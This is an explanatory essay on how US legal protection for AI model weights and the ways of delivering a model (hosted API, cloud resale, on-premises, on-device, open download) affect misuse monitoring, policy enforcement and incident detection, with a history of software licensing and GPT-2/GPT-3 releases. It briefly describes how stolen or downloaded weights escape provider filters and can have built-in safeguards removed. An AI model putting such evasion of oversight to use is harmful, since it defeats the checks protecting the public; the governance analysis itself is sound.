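# How legal protection for AI model weights shapes oversight of AI use

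## Model weights, the law and the ways of delivering a model

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Together with the software that runs them, they make up the working model behind a chatbot, a coding assistant or an image generator. A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell the model's output over a network. It can also give the weights to one customer, to everyone who buys a certain phone, or to anyone who wants to download them.

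US law gives the owner of model weights fairly strong rights while the weights stay secret, and much weaker ones once other people lawfully hold a copy. A company that runs its own model can also record what people ask of it, refuse some requests and investigate an account afterwards, but it can do very little of this if it has given the weights away. Weak legal protection for released weights may therefore help oversight, because it gives makers a reason to keep weights secret, and secrecy lets them watch how people use the model.

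### What a weight file contains

A neural network, the kind of model behind current AI systems, is a long series of simple calculations. In a typical step, the model takes a list of numbers *x* that represents the text it has received, multiplies it by a large grid of numbers *W*, and adds another list *b*. It then applies a simple fixed function to the result, *Wx + b*, and passes the output to the next step. The weights are the numbers in every *W* and *b* in the model.

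Training starts with random weights. The model makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text, and a training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats across a huge body of data. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe the result as a set of arrays that can hold billions of numbers and that do nothing on their own. They need inference software, a program that carries out the calculations on a user's input. Weight files usually come in an interoperable format, and someone who has the weights can usually rewrite the software without difficulty, though very small differences sometimes determine whether the model works properly.

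A programmer writes source code in a language such as Python, and another program translates it into object code, the zeros and ones that a computer executes (WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, sets out the distinction). People can read source code and say what a given line is for, but nobody wrote the weights, and an engineer who reads through them learns almost nothing. A software seller can also ship the object code and hold back the source code, so that customers can run the program but cannot easily change it. Weights cannot be divided this way, because developers alter a model by retraining the same file that runs it. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, a commentary from an Indian legal publication, describes a large language model's code as often unremarkable and its weights as the largest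 single capital investment in building it.

Copying the weights file amounts to copying the model, because the weights are the product of the computing time, the training data and the research that made training efficient, according to a report on protecting weights from theft by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing such a model from scratch has to assemble all of those resources again. Someone who copies the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations, which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4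 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Newer models have long overtaken the ones in these figures, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a copy does not depend on the particular model.

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights sit in a chip's memory, states that a competitor with a copy can serve the model at negligible marginal cost, and that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. The copier also escapes the provider's supervision, because filters that run on the provider's servers are not copied with the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that a thief could also remove the safeguards inside the model.

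The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which helps the owner a little because an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block. An engineer can memorise the model's architecture but not its weights.

### Five ways to deliver a model

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options for delivering a model on a scale from models no outsider can access to models published with all their data and code. Oversight depends on who holds the weights and who can see what users ask, and the options fall into about five groups by these two criteria.

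Makers of the strongest models mostly sell access through their own API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Chat apps work the same way. A hosted model is one that users reach over a network like this while the weights stay with the provider or its cloud partner. The maker controls the weights, and every request is processed on machines that the maker runs or rents, but the maker does not necessarily keep the request. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the verdicts of automated classifiers, and that it keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Some customers get approval for zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves their content out of the logs. "The provider can see requests" can therefore mean that software scans a request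 without keeping it, that a server stores it for a month, or that an employee reads it.

Resale through a cloud company adds a third party. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many makers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the models run in accounts inside AWS that their makers cannot enter. The cloud company therefore holds a working copy of the weights, and it, rather than the maker, can see requests. Under the current rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models. For two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it retains all traffic for the same period, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and its staff may review what the classifier flags. It does not pass the retained material to the makers.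 Securosis, a security research firm, gave a different account, complaining that customers who switched on certain Bedrock models were giving Anthropic their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The terms may have changed between the two accounts.

A maker can also install the model on a customer's own servers, as banks, hospitals and armed forces sometimes want. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, reporting on the RAND study, lists this "on-prem" deployment beside the public API among the settings where weights need protection. The customer then holds the file, normally under a contract that restricts its use, and requests need never leave the customer's network. The maker sees only what the customer or the installed software reports back. Special hardware could in principle let a customer run weights that it cannot read. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker,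 Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of security work by importance. Hardware enclaves that shield weights and other components while a model runs came fourth.

The weights of an on-device model are stored on the user's phone or laptop, and the model runs there. The maker or the device company may encrypt the file or hide it in the operating system, but the user physically has it. A request can be processed entirely on the device, in which case no company sees it.

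Open download is the least restrictive way to deliver a model. The maker posts the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them under the attached licence. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can undo this, because a platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down but copies on other people's disks remain. The maker sees none of the requests that people send to their own copies. Many users of open-weight models instead rent access from a hosting company, which might see their requests but may not monitor them. AWS's rule on flagged OpenAI traffic excludes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, even when they run on AWS's machines. A plausible reason is that a customer who disliked the monitoring could run the same model elsewhere.

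### Trade secret, copyright, licence and contract

Trade secret law protects information for as long as it stays secret. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers technical and scientific information in any form, including program code, on two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, divides the definition into three findings, one of which is that the information is actually secret. Weights kept on a well-guarded server easily fit the definition.

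An owner can then take legal action against anyone who acquires the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or espionage, and against anyone who uses or discloses it with reason to know that it came from a theft or a breach of confidence. The owner has no such claim against someone who works out the secret by lawful reverse engineering, an exception that matters for rivals who learn from a model's answers.

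The trade secret right also ends when the secrecy does. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) concerned test data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had filed with a federal agency. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data. The court treated its trade secrets as property, but explained that if an owner publishes a secret, or discloses it to people with no duty to protect it, "his property right is extinguished". This applied even if the data stayed useful to Monsanto, because the value of the right lay in the advantage over competitors. The case was about Missouri law and compensation for government takings, not software, but by the same reasoning a company that posts its weights for download can go on using them but has no secret left to enforce. A maker can keep its right while sharing weights with a cloud company or customer that has promised to guard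 them. WIPO's guide observes that secrecy works particularly well for AI when only the system's output leaves the organisation.

Unlike trade secret protection, copyright survives publication, and unlike a contract, it binds people who never dealt with the owner. A novelist can sell a million copies and still stop a stranger from printing more. The United States Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects "original works of authorship" but not a process, system or method of operation. Source code qualifies because a person wrote it, although a rival can still write different code that does the same job. Weights are harder to protect because US law requires a human author, while a training process sets the numbers, and because the numbers are arguably purely functional. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practice guide with a US chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes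 copyright in weights as unlikely and notes that no US decision has squarely established it, which leaves trade secret and contract as the main protections. Patents help little, since bare numerical values fall outside the categories of invention that US patent law recognises.

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. A contract is an exchange of promises, and it binds only the people who made them. Ordinary software comes with both, so the difference seldom matters, but it could decide a case about weights. Suppose a maker posts weights on terms that forbid surveillance. Anna accepts the terms, downloads the file and passes a copy to Ben, who has not accepted them and builds a surveillance tool. If copyright covers the weights, the maker can sue Ben for copying them without permission. Otherwise, the maker has no contract with Ben to enforce, and no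 trade secret because it published the file.

Henderson and Lemley make the same argument about a model's outputs. A user can post outputs online, and a competitor who finds them there never agreed to the ban on training with them. Even Anna's promise may be unenforceable, because some US courts, under a doctrine called preemption, will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying that copyright law allows.

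A provider that hosts its model depends much less on these legal protections, because it can close a user's account. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had gone beyond suspending accounts and sought damages or an injunction under its terms of use.

### Four kinds of oversight

Misuse monitoring means having software, people or both check requests and answers for signs of harmful use. Usage policy enforcement means acting on the provider's list of forbidden uses, for example by refusing a request, warning a customer or suspending an account. A provider may notice a pattern of misuse and do nothing about it, or publish a strict policy without checking whether customers follow it.

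Structured access means letting people use or study a model through controlled channels without giving them the weights. A provider might open a new model to a few vetted organisations before the public, or let customers adapt it through an API. Incident detection means finding out that something serious has gone wrong and tracing how it happened. Monitoring checks traffic for signs that harm might follow, whereas an incident investigation often starts with the harm and works back, which requires records. Governments have begun to ask for incident detection. Developers who signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office, as Bengio and colleagues describe.

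The table shows who could perform each function under each route. Companies do not always perform the functions that a route makes possible.

| Delivery route | Misuse monitoring | Usage policy enforcement | Structured access | Incident detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own API | Maker | Maker, by refusal or suspension | Yes | Maker, while logs last |
| Resale through a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, for its own terms and the maker's | Yes | Cloud company; the maker depends on it |
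| Customer's servers | Customer | Customer day to day; maker through the contract | Only if hardware keeps the customer from reading the file | Customer, if it keeps records |
| On-device | Filters on the device | Filters and software updates | Only if the device locks the file | Mostly user reports |
| Open download | Nobody, unless a company hosts the model | Licence terms; platforms can remove copies | No | Mostly visible effects in the world |

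### From secrecy to oversight

The claim that legal protection shapes oversight is a chain of four steps.

1. Copyright in weights is doubtful, so an owner who wants legal protection has to keep them secret.
2. To keep them secret, the owner leaves them on servers that it controls, or that a partner controls under a duty of confidence.
3. Users then have to send their requests to those servers.
4. Whoever runs the servers can log the requests, refuse some of them and investigate others later.

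Requests travel to wherever the model runs as a matter of engineering. The claim that companies keep weights on servers *because of* the law is about motive, and is much harder to establish. The last step in the argument concerns only what a provider is able to do. A provider may agree to store nothing, and in cloud resale the company that holds the logs is not the company that made the model.

Providers could also have other motives for hosting their models. A large model needs expensive specialised chips, which most customers do not own and would not keep busy, so sharing them may be cheaper. Henderson and Lemley remark that it is not obvious what AI companies sell beyond access to the computing power that generates the answers. Hosting may also bring in more revenue, because the provider can charge for every request and change the price at will, whereas a provider that sells the file earns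 nothing more from a buyer who can copy it.

Another motive for limiting who holds the weights is to prevent theft, since every additional place that holds a copy must be defended. Bengio and colleagues describe the weights of closed models as attractive targets for attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, but they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The remaining motive is safety. A maker worried about misuse may want to be able to correct, restrict or withdraw a model, and permanently loses that control by releasing it openly.

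These motives are hard to separate by watching what companies do. The encryption and access controls that keep out thieves are also "reasonable measures" under trade secret law, so a locked-down server is consistent with either motive. The motives would lead to different behavior if the law changed. If Congress created a right in weights that survived publication, a company that hosts its model for legal reasons would have less reason to keep the weights private, while one that hosts because the model needs a large number of chips would continue as before.

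## From licensed copies to hosted software, 1969 to 2018

Ordinary software has already gone through a similar legal change. In the 1960s it was unclear how far copyright protected computer programs. By 1983 a US appeals court had held that it protected even the zeros and ones that only a machine reads, and vendors kept this protection no matter how many copies they sold. They could then ship programs to strangers, and did. From the late 1990s many vendors began keeping their programs on their own servers, even though software copyright was as strong as ever.

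### IBM puts a price on programs

Computer makers in the 1960s gave most of their programs away. IBM reportedly spent $50 to $60 million on software for its System/360 computers and recovered the money through the price of the machines (Sherman, *Intangible Machines*, 2024). Its free catalogue also included some programs written by customers. Two members of the IBM task force that ended this arrangement describe it in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985).

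Independent software firms struggled to compete with free programs. Applied Data Research sold Autoflow, which drew flowcharts of other programs, and complained of losing sales once IBM gave its customers a similar tool. The firm sued IBM under antitrust law in April 1969, and the Justice Department filed its own case that year. In June IBM announced that it would charge separately for programs from January 1970, a step known as unbundling. Watts Humphrey, who ran programming at IBM in the 1960s, recalls in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* that the company's lawyers worried about the rule against tying, which bars a monopolist from making customers take one product to get another. Williams said that the main aim was to head off the Justice Department, and that IBM would have waited another five years if it could. Antitrust law therefore helped to turn software into a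 separate product.

IBM now needed a way to stop paying customers from passing programs on. Copyright looked usable but weak, partly because the first-sale rule lets someone who buys a copy of a work resell it without asking. *The Licensing Corner*, an article on the resulting agreement, reports that IBM's lawyers believed they could avoid the rule by licensing programs instead of selling them. Amy Thomas, a copyright researcher, traced the agreement to 1969 with the help of IBM's archivist. Both the customer and IBM had to sign it, and it allowed back-up copies, modifications and even reverse engineering. The task force had also considered encrypting programs or locking each one to a single machine, but rejected such measures as inconvenient for users and expensive for IBM. Only the programs that IBM charged for came with a licence. Williams recalled that IBM released its operating systems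 free, with no licence and no copyright.

A signed licence works well when the seller knows its customers. Most software products of the late 1960s cost between $5,000 and $100,000, and their makers trained the buyers' staff and supplied regular updates. Sherman quotes an industry representative who thought a data-processing manager would not cheat because he could lose his job. Another executive remembered the whole industry as "paranoid about things that didn't happen", and said theft became a huge problem only with the personal computer. Historians differ on how much these firms relied on secrecy. *Not All Bad* (Campbell-Kelly, 2005) calls trade secrecy endemic to the early industry, while Sherman finds little interest in it. Software could plausibly stay secret among a small group of corporate customers under signed agreements, but not among the general public.

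### Copyright reaches machine code

In 1974, Congress set up the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works to study how copyright should apply to computers. The commission's 1978 *Final Report* explains why trade secrecy would not suit a mass market. A firm that writes a program for one large company can bind that company to secrecy, but a firm that sells a program over the counter to schools, small businesses and hobbyists reveals the secret to all of them. The owner also has to pay for security, and passes part of that cost on to users. The commission preferred copyright, which needs no secrecy. It also observed that writing a program costs far more than duplicating one, the same imbalance that RAND found in model weights.

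Congress adopted the commission's proposals almost word for word in the Computer Software Copyright Act of 1980. The act defined a computer program as "a set of statements or instructions" for use in a computer to bring about a certain result. Because a computer copies a program into its memory to run it, a plain ban on copying would have made ordinary use illegal. A new section 117 of the copyright statute therefore let the owner of a copy make a backup and any copies needed to run the program.

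Vendors mostly ship object code, so the act was of limited use to them unless it covered object code too. The Third Circuit's *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (1983) settled most of the doubt about whether it did. Franklin made a computer that could run software written for the Apple II, and it did not deny copying 14 of Apple's operating system programs to make this possible. The trial judge had refused to order Franklin to stop while the case went on, because he doubted that copyright covered such programs.

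One of the trial judge's doubts was whether copyright protects something that people cannot read. This doubt went back to a 1908 Supreme Court decision that a punched paper roll for a player piano was not a copy of the music. The appeals court replied that Congress had abandoned this view in 1976, when it extended copyright to works that people can perceive only "with the aid of a machine or device". It also reasoned that the 1980 definition of a computer program had to include object code, because computers can directly use only object code. The court held that a program stored permanently in a chip could still be protected.

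Franklin mainly argued that an operating system is a method of running a machine, and that copyright does not protect methods. The court answered that Apple was claiming only its own set of instructions, and that others remained free to write different instructions for the same job. Copyright would not protect a program that was the only practical way of doing the job, and the court left that question to the trial judge. Franklin's wish for full compatibility with Apple's software was "a commercial and competitive objective" and did not count. The court only told the judge to reconsider a preliminary order, but a year later Nussbaum (1984), in *Software Protection*, was already crediting the decision with helping to stabilise the law.

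A vendor could now sell software to people it did not know or trust. Buyers received only object code, which hid much of how the program worked, and the vendor could sue anyone who copied it without permission. According to Campbell-Kelly, however, copyright did little in practice to prevent cloning or reverse engineering, so vendors tried to prevent them with licences.

### Licences inside the box

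People who bought a program in a shop did not sign an agreement with its maker, so vendors put a licence in the package and declared that the customer accepted it by opening the plastic wrapping or using the program. These were called "shrink-wrap licences" after the wrapping. It was unclear whether this created a contract, or whether a contract could take away freedoms that copyright law left to the buyer.

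In *Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software, Ltd* (1988), the Fifth Circuit ruled against the vendor. Vault made copy-protected disks on which other companies sold their software. Each disk carried a small physical mark and a program that prevented the software from running unless the original disk was in the drive. Quaid loaded Vault's program into a computer, worked out how it operated, and sold a product that made the program accept a copied disk as the original. Vault's licence barred customers from decompiling or disassembling the program (turning its object code back into a form people can follow), and a Louisiana statute declared such bans enforceable. Vault sought an injunction and $100 million in damages.

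Vault lost on every claim. The court held that section 117 allowed Quaid to load Vault's program into memory, even though Quaid did so to defeat it. Quaid's product also had a lawful use, because owners may make working back-ups. (Congress restricted tools for breaking copy protection ten years later.) The court held that the licence's ban on decompiling was unenforceable. Federal law gave the owner of a program certain rights to copy and adapt it, and it preempted the Louisiana provision that let vendors remove those rights.

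The 1978 commission had proposed giving these rights to any "rightful possessor" of a copy, but Congress gave them only to owners. A customer who does not own a copy cannot rely on section 117, so vendors had good reason to insist that they licensed their programs rather than sold them. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit largely accepted this approach in *Vernor v. Autodesk*, a dispute over second-hand design software.

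The best-known decision in favour of shrink-wrap licences is the Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database to the public on compact discs for about $150 and charged businesses more. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, although it did protect the accompanying search program. ProCD relied on a licence that restricted the cheaper version to non-commercial use, so that businesses would not buy it. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a set in 1994, ignored the licence and sold access to the listings on the web for less than ProCD's commercial price.

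Zeidenberg argued that nobody can agree to terms hidden inside a box. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg in Context* (2014), which includes his own account, reports that the outside of his box offered "unlimited access and unlimited use" of the listings and mentioned the enclosed licence only at the bottom, in tiny type. Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the court, replied that people often pay first and see the detailed terms later, as with insurance policies, airline tickets and radio warranties. The court held that there was a contract because ProCD's program showed the licence on screen and would not continue until the user accepted it, and a buyer who disliked the terms could return the package for a refund.

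The court also rejected the argument that federal copyright law displaced the licence, because the licence, unlike a copyright, did not bind strangers. Someone who found the discs in the street could use the listings without breaking any promise to ProCD. Easterbrook thought such licences could also help consumers, because a company that could not charge different customers different prices would have to raise the price consumers paid. He added that licences let vendors distribute object code while keeping the source code secret.

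The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The trial judge in *Vault* had held that the licence depended on the Louisiana statute, so once the statute was held unenforceable, the licence was too. ProCD relied on ordinary contract law. Vault was also trying to forbid something a federal statute specifically allowed. Still, ProCD used a contract to control facts that copyright law, by design, leaves free for anyone to copy, and it is not clear why a form in a box should be able to do that. Some US courts have disagreed with Easterbrook.

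### What a vendor could learn about use

Copyright and licences gave vendors rights over how people used a program, but hardly any way to see how they used it. Vault's disks checked for the original but sent no information to Vault. ProCD's licence appeared on the screen every time the program ran, yet ProCD could not tell whether the person accepting it was looking up a friend or building a business mailing list. Zeidenberg's breach was visible because he sold the listings on the public web. A company that printed address labels from the $150 discs would probably have gone unnoticed.

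Business licences often allowed the vendor to audit a customer by inspecting its computers or records and comparing the number of installed copies with the number it had paid for. Vendors could use activation keys for a cruder check on everyone else. By 1996 some customers were downloading programs and buying a serial number to unlock them, as the Seventh Circuit noted. With Windows XP in 2001, Microsoft began to link each key to a code calculated from the computer's components, so it could detect when one key was used on many machines. Later, programs also sent their makers automatic reports over the internet, called telemetry, about crashes, hardware and which features people used.

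Vendors could use these methods to learn how many copies were running and how well they worked, but rarely what anyone was doing with them. The maker of a word processor might learn that a copy had crashed during printing, but not that the user was printing a forged contract. Crash reports were a partial exception, because the memory snapshots in them could contain fragments of an open document.

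### Software without a copy

ProCD had already offered its database through America Online, an early internet service, for about $3 an hour. It tailored this version so that only the general public would find it useful. Online, ProCD could keep business users out by omitting the features they needed, instead of relying on a promise as it did with the discs. Online users also never held a copy of the database.

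In the 1960s, when few organisations could afford a computer, time-sharing companies rented out the use of programs on their own machines over telephone lines. The practice returned in the late 1990s, when customers had plenty of computers. Salesforce, founded in 1999, ran its program for managing sales contacts on its own servers, let customers use it through a web browser, and charged a monthly fee for each user. Its advertising slogan was "No software". In 2006 Google released a word processor that ran in the browser, and Microsoft followed with online versions of its Office programs.

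A customer of such a service receives web pages and some code that runs in the browser, but no copy of the program on the server. A rival therefore has nothing to decompile and can only try different inputs and observe the outputs. Hosting also removed the commission's main objection to trade secrecy, because a company could now serve millions of strangers without disclosing the secret to any of them. Because customers' documents and records were now stored on the vendor's machines, the vendor could in principle examine them, within the limits of its contracts, privacy law and any encryption.

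The vendor can also close an account at once. In 2010, WikiLeaks was publishing leaked US diplomatic cables and moved its website to servers rented from Amazon Web Services. Amazon stopped hosting the site on December 1, within days of its arrival, and needed no court order to do so. The company said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to their content and to make sure that content injured nobody. Staff of Senator Joseph Lieberman had asked Amazon about the site the day before, but Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason. To stop a customer from using boxed software, a vendor would have had to sue, and the customer could have kept running the program in the meantime.

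After Amazon suspended its service, WikiLeaks soon found hosts in Europe and continued publishing. Amazon didn't have to search its customers' data to find the cables, because they were on front pages around the world. It would have found it much harder to notice a customer who was doing harm in private.

### Copyleft and the Affero licence

The difference between a copy and a service also mattered to programmers who gave their work away. Richard Stallman published the GNU General Public License (GPL) in 1989. It lets anyone run, change and share a program, but a person who distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms, a condition called copyleft. The condition is enforceable because copyright would forbid distributing the program without the licence.

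A company that changes a GPL program and runs it on its own servers is not distributing the program, so it does not owe users the source code, even if millions of people use the program through a browser. Version 3 of the licence, from 2007, confirms that use over a network does not count as passing on a copy. Hosting therefore let companies build on free software and keep their improvements secret, which copyleft was supposed to prevent.

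Affero, a web services company, published a modified GPL in 2002 to close the gap. The Free Software Foundation, which maintains the GPL, issued its own version in 2007 as the GNU Affero General Public License. Under section 13, anyone who modifies the program must offer the modified source code to all users who interact with it over a network, but a company that runs the program unchanged has no such duty. The licence can impose this condition even on a company that distributes no copies, because modifying a program normally requires the copyright owner's permission.

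Some vendors found even the Affero licence too narrow. MongoDB, which had released its database under it, switched to its own licence in October 2018. Under the new terms, anyone who sells the database as a service must also publish the software around it, such as the tools for monitoring and back-up. All these licences depend on copyright in the program. Without copyright, as Henderson and Lemley point out, a copyleft licence becomes close to meaningless, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to attach one to model weights. These licences also don't let the author see how people use the program, because they require operators to publish code but don't require them to report on their customers.

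### Why vendors moved to hosting anyway

Companies mostly moved to hosted software after copyright in programs was well established. If they had moved only because the law failed to protect copies, they should have done so in the 1970s and gone back to licensing copies after *Apple v. Franklin*. Hosting had clear commercial advantages. A vendor that hosts its program can fix a fault once for everybody, whereas a vendor of boxed software may have to support several old versions on thousands of different machines. Hosting also suits subscriptions, which bring in steady income and spare the vendor from persuading customers to buy an upgrade every few years.

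Neither benefit strictly requires hosting. Adobe announced in 2013 that it would sell new versions of Photoshop and its other design software only by subscription, but the programs still ran on customers' own computers and occasionally checked online that the customer had paid. Fast internet connections also made installed programs much easier to update. Hosting has a clearer advantage against piracy. A pirate can remove the online check from a copy of Photoshop, but has no copy of a hosted program to alter. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for vendors, estimated that 43% of the software installed on personal computers worldwide in 2013 was unlicensed. The group had an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would mean that a right that is strong in court can be very hard to enforce against millions of people at home.

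The law still had some influence on the move to hosting. Hosting protected vendors from the kind of study that the court allowed in *Vault*, made secrecy practical again, and let companies keep their changes to GPL programs private. But these benefits only added to the reasons vendors already had for hosting. Firm copyright probably had more influence in keeping the sale of copies workable for games, operating systems and phone apps, which companies continued to ship in enormous numbers. At the end of 2018, the owner of a large AI model had most of the same commercial reasons to host it, and no comparable assurance that copyright would protect the weights if they were shipped.

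## The first model APIs and the first use licences, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no commercial product, began releasing GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It released the model in stages over nine months. With its next model, GPT-3, it kept the weights private and sold access through an API. In 2022 other developers instead gave away the weights of large models under licences that listed forbidden uses.

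### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, along with the training data and the training code. It published a version with 124 million weights, a technical paper and the code for generating text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It knew that some researchers could build a copy, but expected that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

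By May OpenAI had settled on a "staged release" of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. It released a version with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Others built similar models before the full release. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they were able to build one.

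Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research organisations, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Some partners signed an agreement and received the model, some used a secure interface to generate text, and some may have had both. The agreement barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. They had to report on their research every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Software firms had signed similar agreements in the 1960s with customers they knew. The method was just as hard to extend to strangers, because each agreement took a long time to negotiate and each extra partner made a leak more likely.

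The partners' findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, including the manifestos of mass shooters, and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because readers found its text only slightly more convincing than that of the version already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72), and partly because the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

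OpenAI's staff had looked for misuse by watching public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but these people showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe this way. OpenAI had few better options, because it received no record when someone ran a downloaded copy of GPT-2. The evidence also came from months when the public had only the smaller versions, so it was a weak guide to what people would do with the largest.

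Intellectual property had no visible part in these decisions. The partner agreement would have helped OpenAI claim the unreleased versions as a trade secret. But the company gave up any such claim by posting the weights in November, which a developer mainly worried about legal protection would have been unlikely to do.

### GPT-3 and OpenAI's reasons for an API

GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2 and reportedly cost more than $10 million to train. When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it admitted only selected customers, in what it called a private beta. Developers had to pass a review before launching a product built on GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) asked how risky the product was, who would use it, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was, since a tool that lets anyone generate unlimited text on any subject is easier to misuse than one with a narrow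 purpose. The company would cut off customers whose products caused harm through harassment, deception, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), or who did too little to stop their users from causing it.

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could afford an API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access to an API, which it could not do with a model it had released.

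OpenAI gave no legal reason for the decision. It did not mention copyright, trade secrets or the difficulty of enforcing a licence. When OpenAI (2024) discussed the decision again in a comment to a US government agency, it repeated the points about funding and misuse and still gave no legal reason.

This is the most direct evidence available on why OpenAI kept GPT-3, the first large commercial language model, on its own servers, and it counts against the idea that intellectual property law drove the choice. It is not conclusive, because a company that doubts its own copyright has good reason not to say so. The funding reason may also depend implicitly on the law, since OpenAI could charge for GPT-3 only if customers could not get it free elsewhere. With firm copyright in weights, OpenAI might have sold copies under licence, as software vendors did after *Apple v. Franklin*. But copyright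 would not have made GPT-3 cheaper to run or let OpenAI take back a copy from someone who misused it. The law may have added to OpenAI's reasons for choosing an API, but its other reasons were sufficient.

OpenAI's later change of course supports the same conclusion. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open release, and it prepared to publish a new open-weight model. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told Fortune (2025) that such a model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use its API, such as a financial company that keeps customer data on its own machines. The market had changed by then, but no US court or statute had made weights safer to release.

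### Using a model without possessing it

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named this way of delivering a model and set out a theory of it. He argued from the fact that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that can do things like finish an essay or sort social media posts by political view. A developer who publishes the file gives away both. Under structured access, users can work with the tool but do not get enough information to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

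Shevlane argued that developers could not get the same result by publishing some information and withholding the rest. Researchers at Microsoft had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies, by releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which let them use it for anything. Shevlane did not think people could know enough to use a model well without also knowing enough to use it badly. He put GPT-2 in the same category because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Developers also cannot take back published information, and its recipients can pass it on.

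Structured access needs two types of control. Controls on use limit who may use a model and for what. For example, a developer who does not want a model used to diagnose illnesses could leave medical text out of the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it that way. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from evading these limits by retraining the model or building a similar one. Without this second type of control, a user who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards.

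A developer can apply some controls to a model that runs on the user's computer. Shevlane described methods of encrypting weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, and of adding extra weights that ruin its performance if anyone changes them. But he called local control "an uphill struggle", because a determined user might recover the model and the developer cannot directly watch how people use it.

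Hosting makes control much easier. The provider can set different rules for different purposes, limit the number of requests, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. With GPT-3, OpenAI treated extracting keywords as generally safe, banned spam, and decided case by case on products that wrote social media posts. It could also see the instructions a product sent to the model. If a developer had promised a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, OpenAI could in theory notice if the developer loosened the instructions to let the chatbot discuss anything. Limits on requests also make it harder to train a rival model on the hosted model's answers. Shevlane suggested giving different types of user different levels of access, and leading providers were doing this by 2026.

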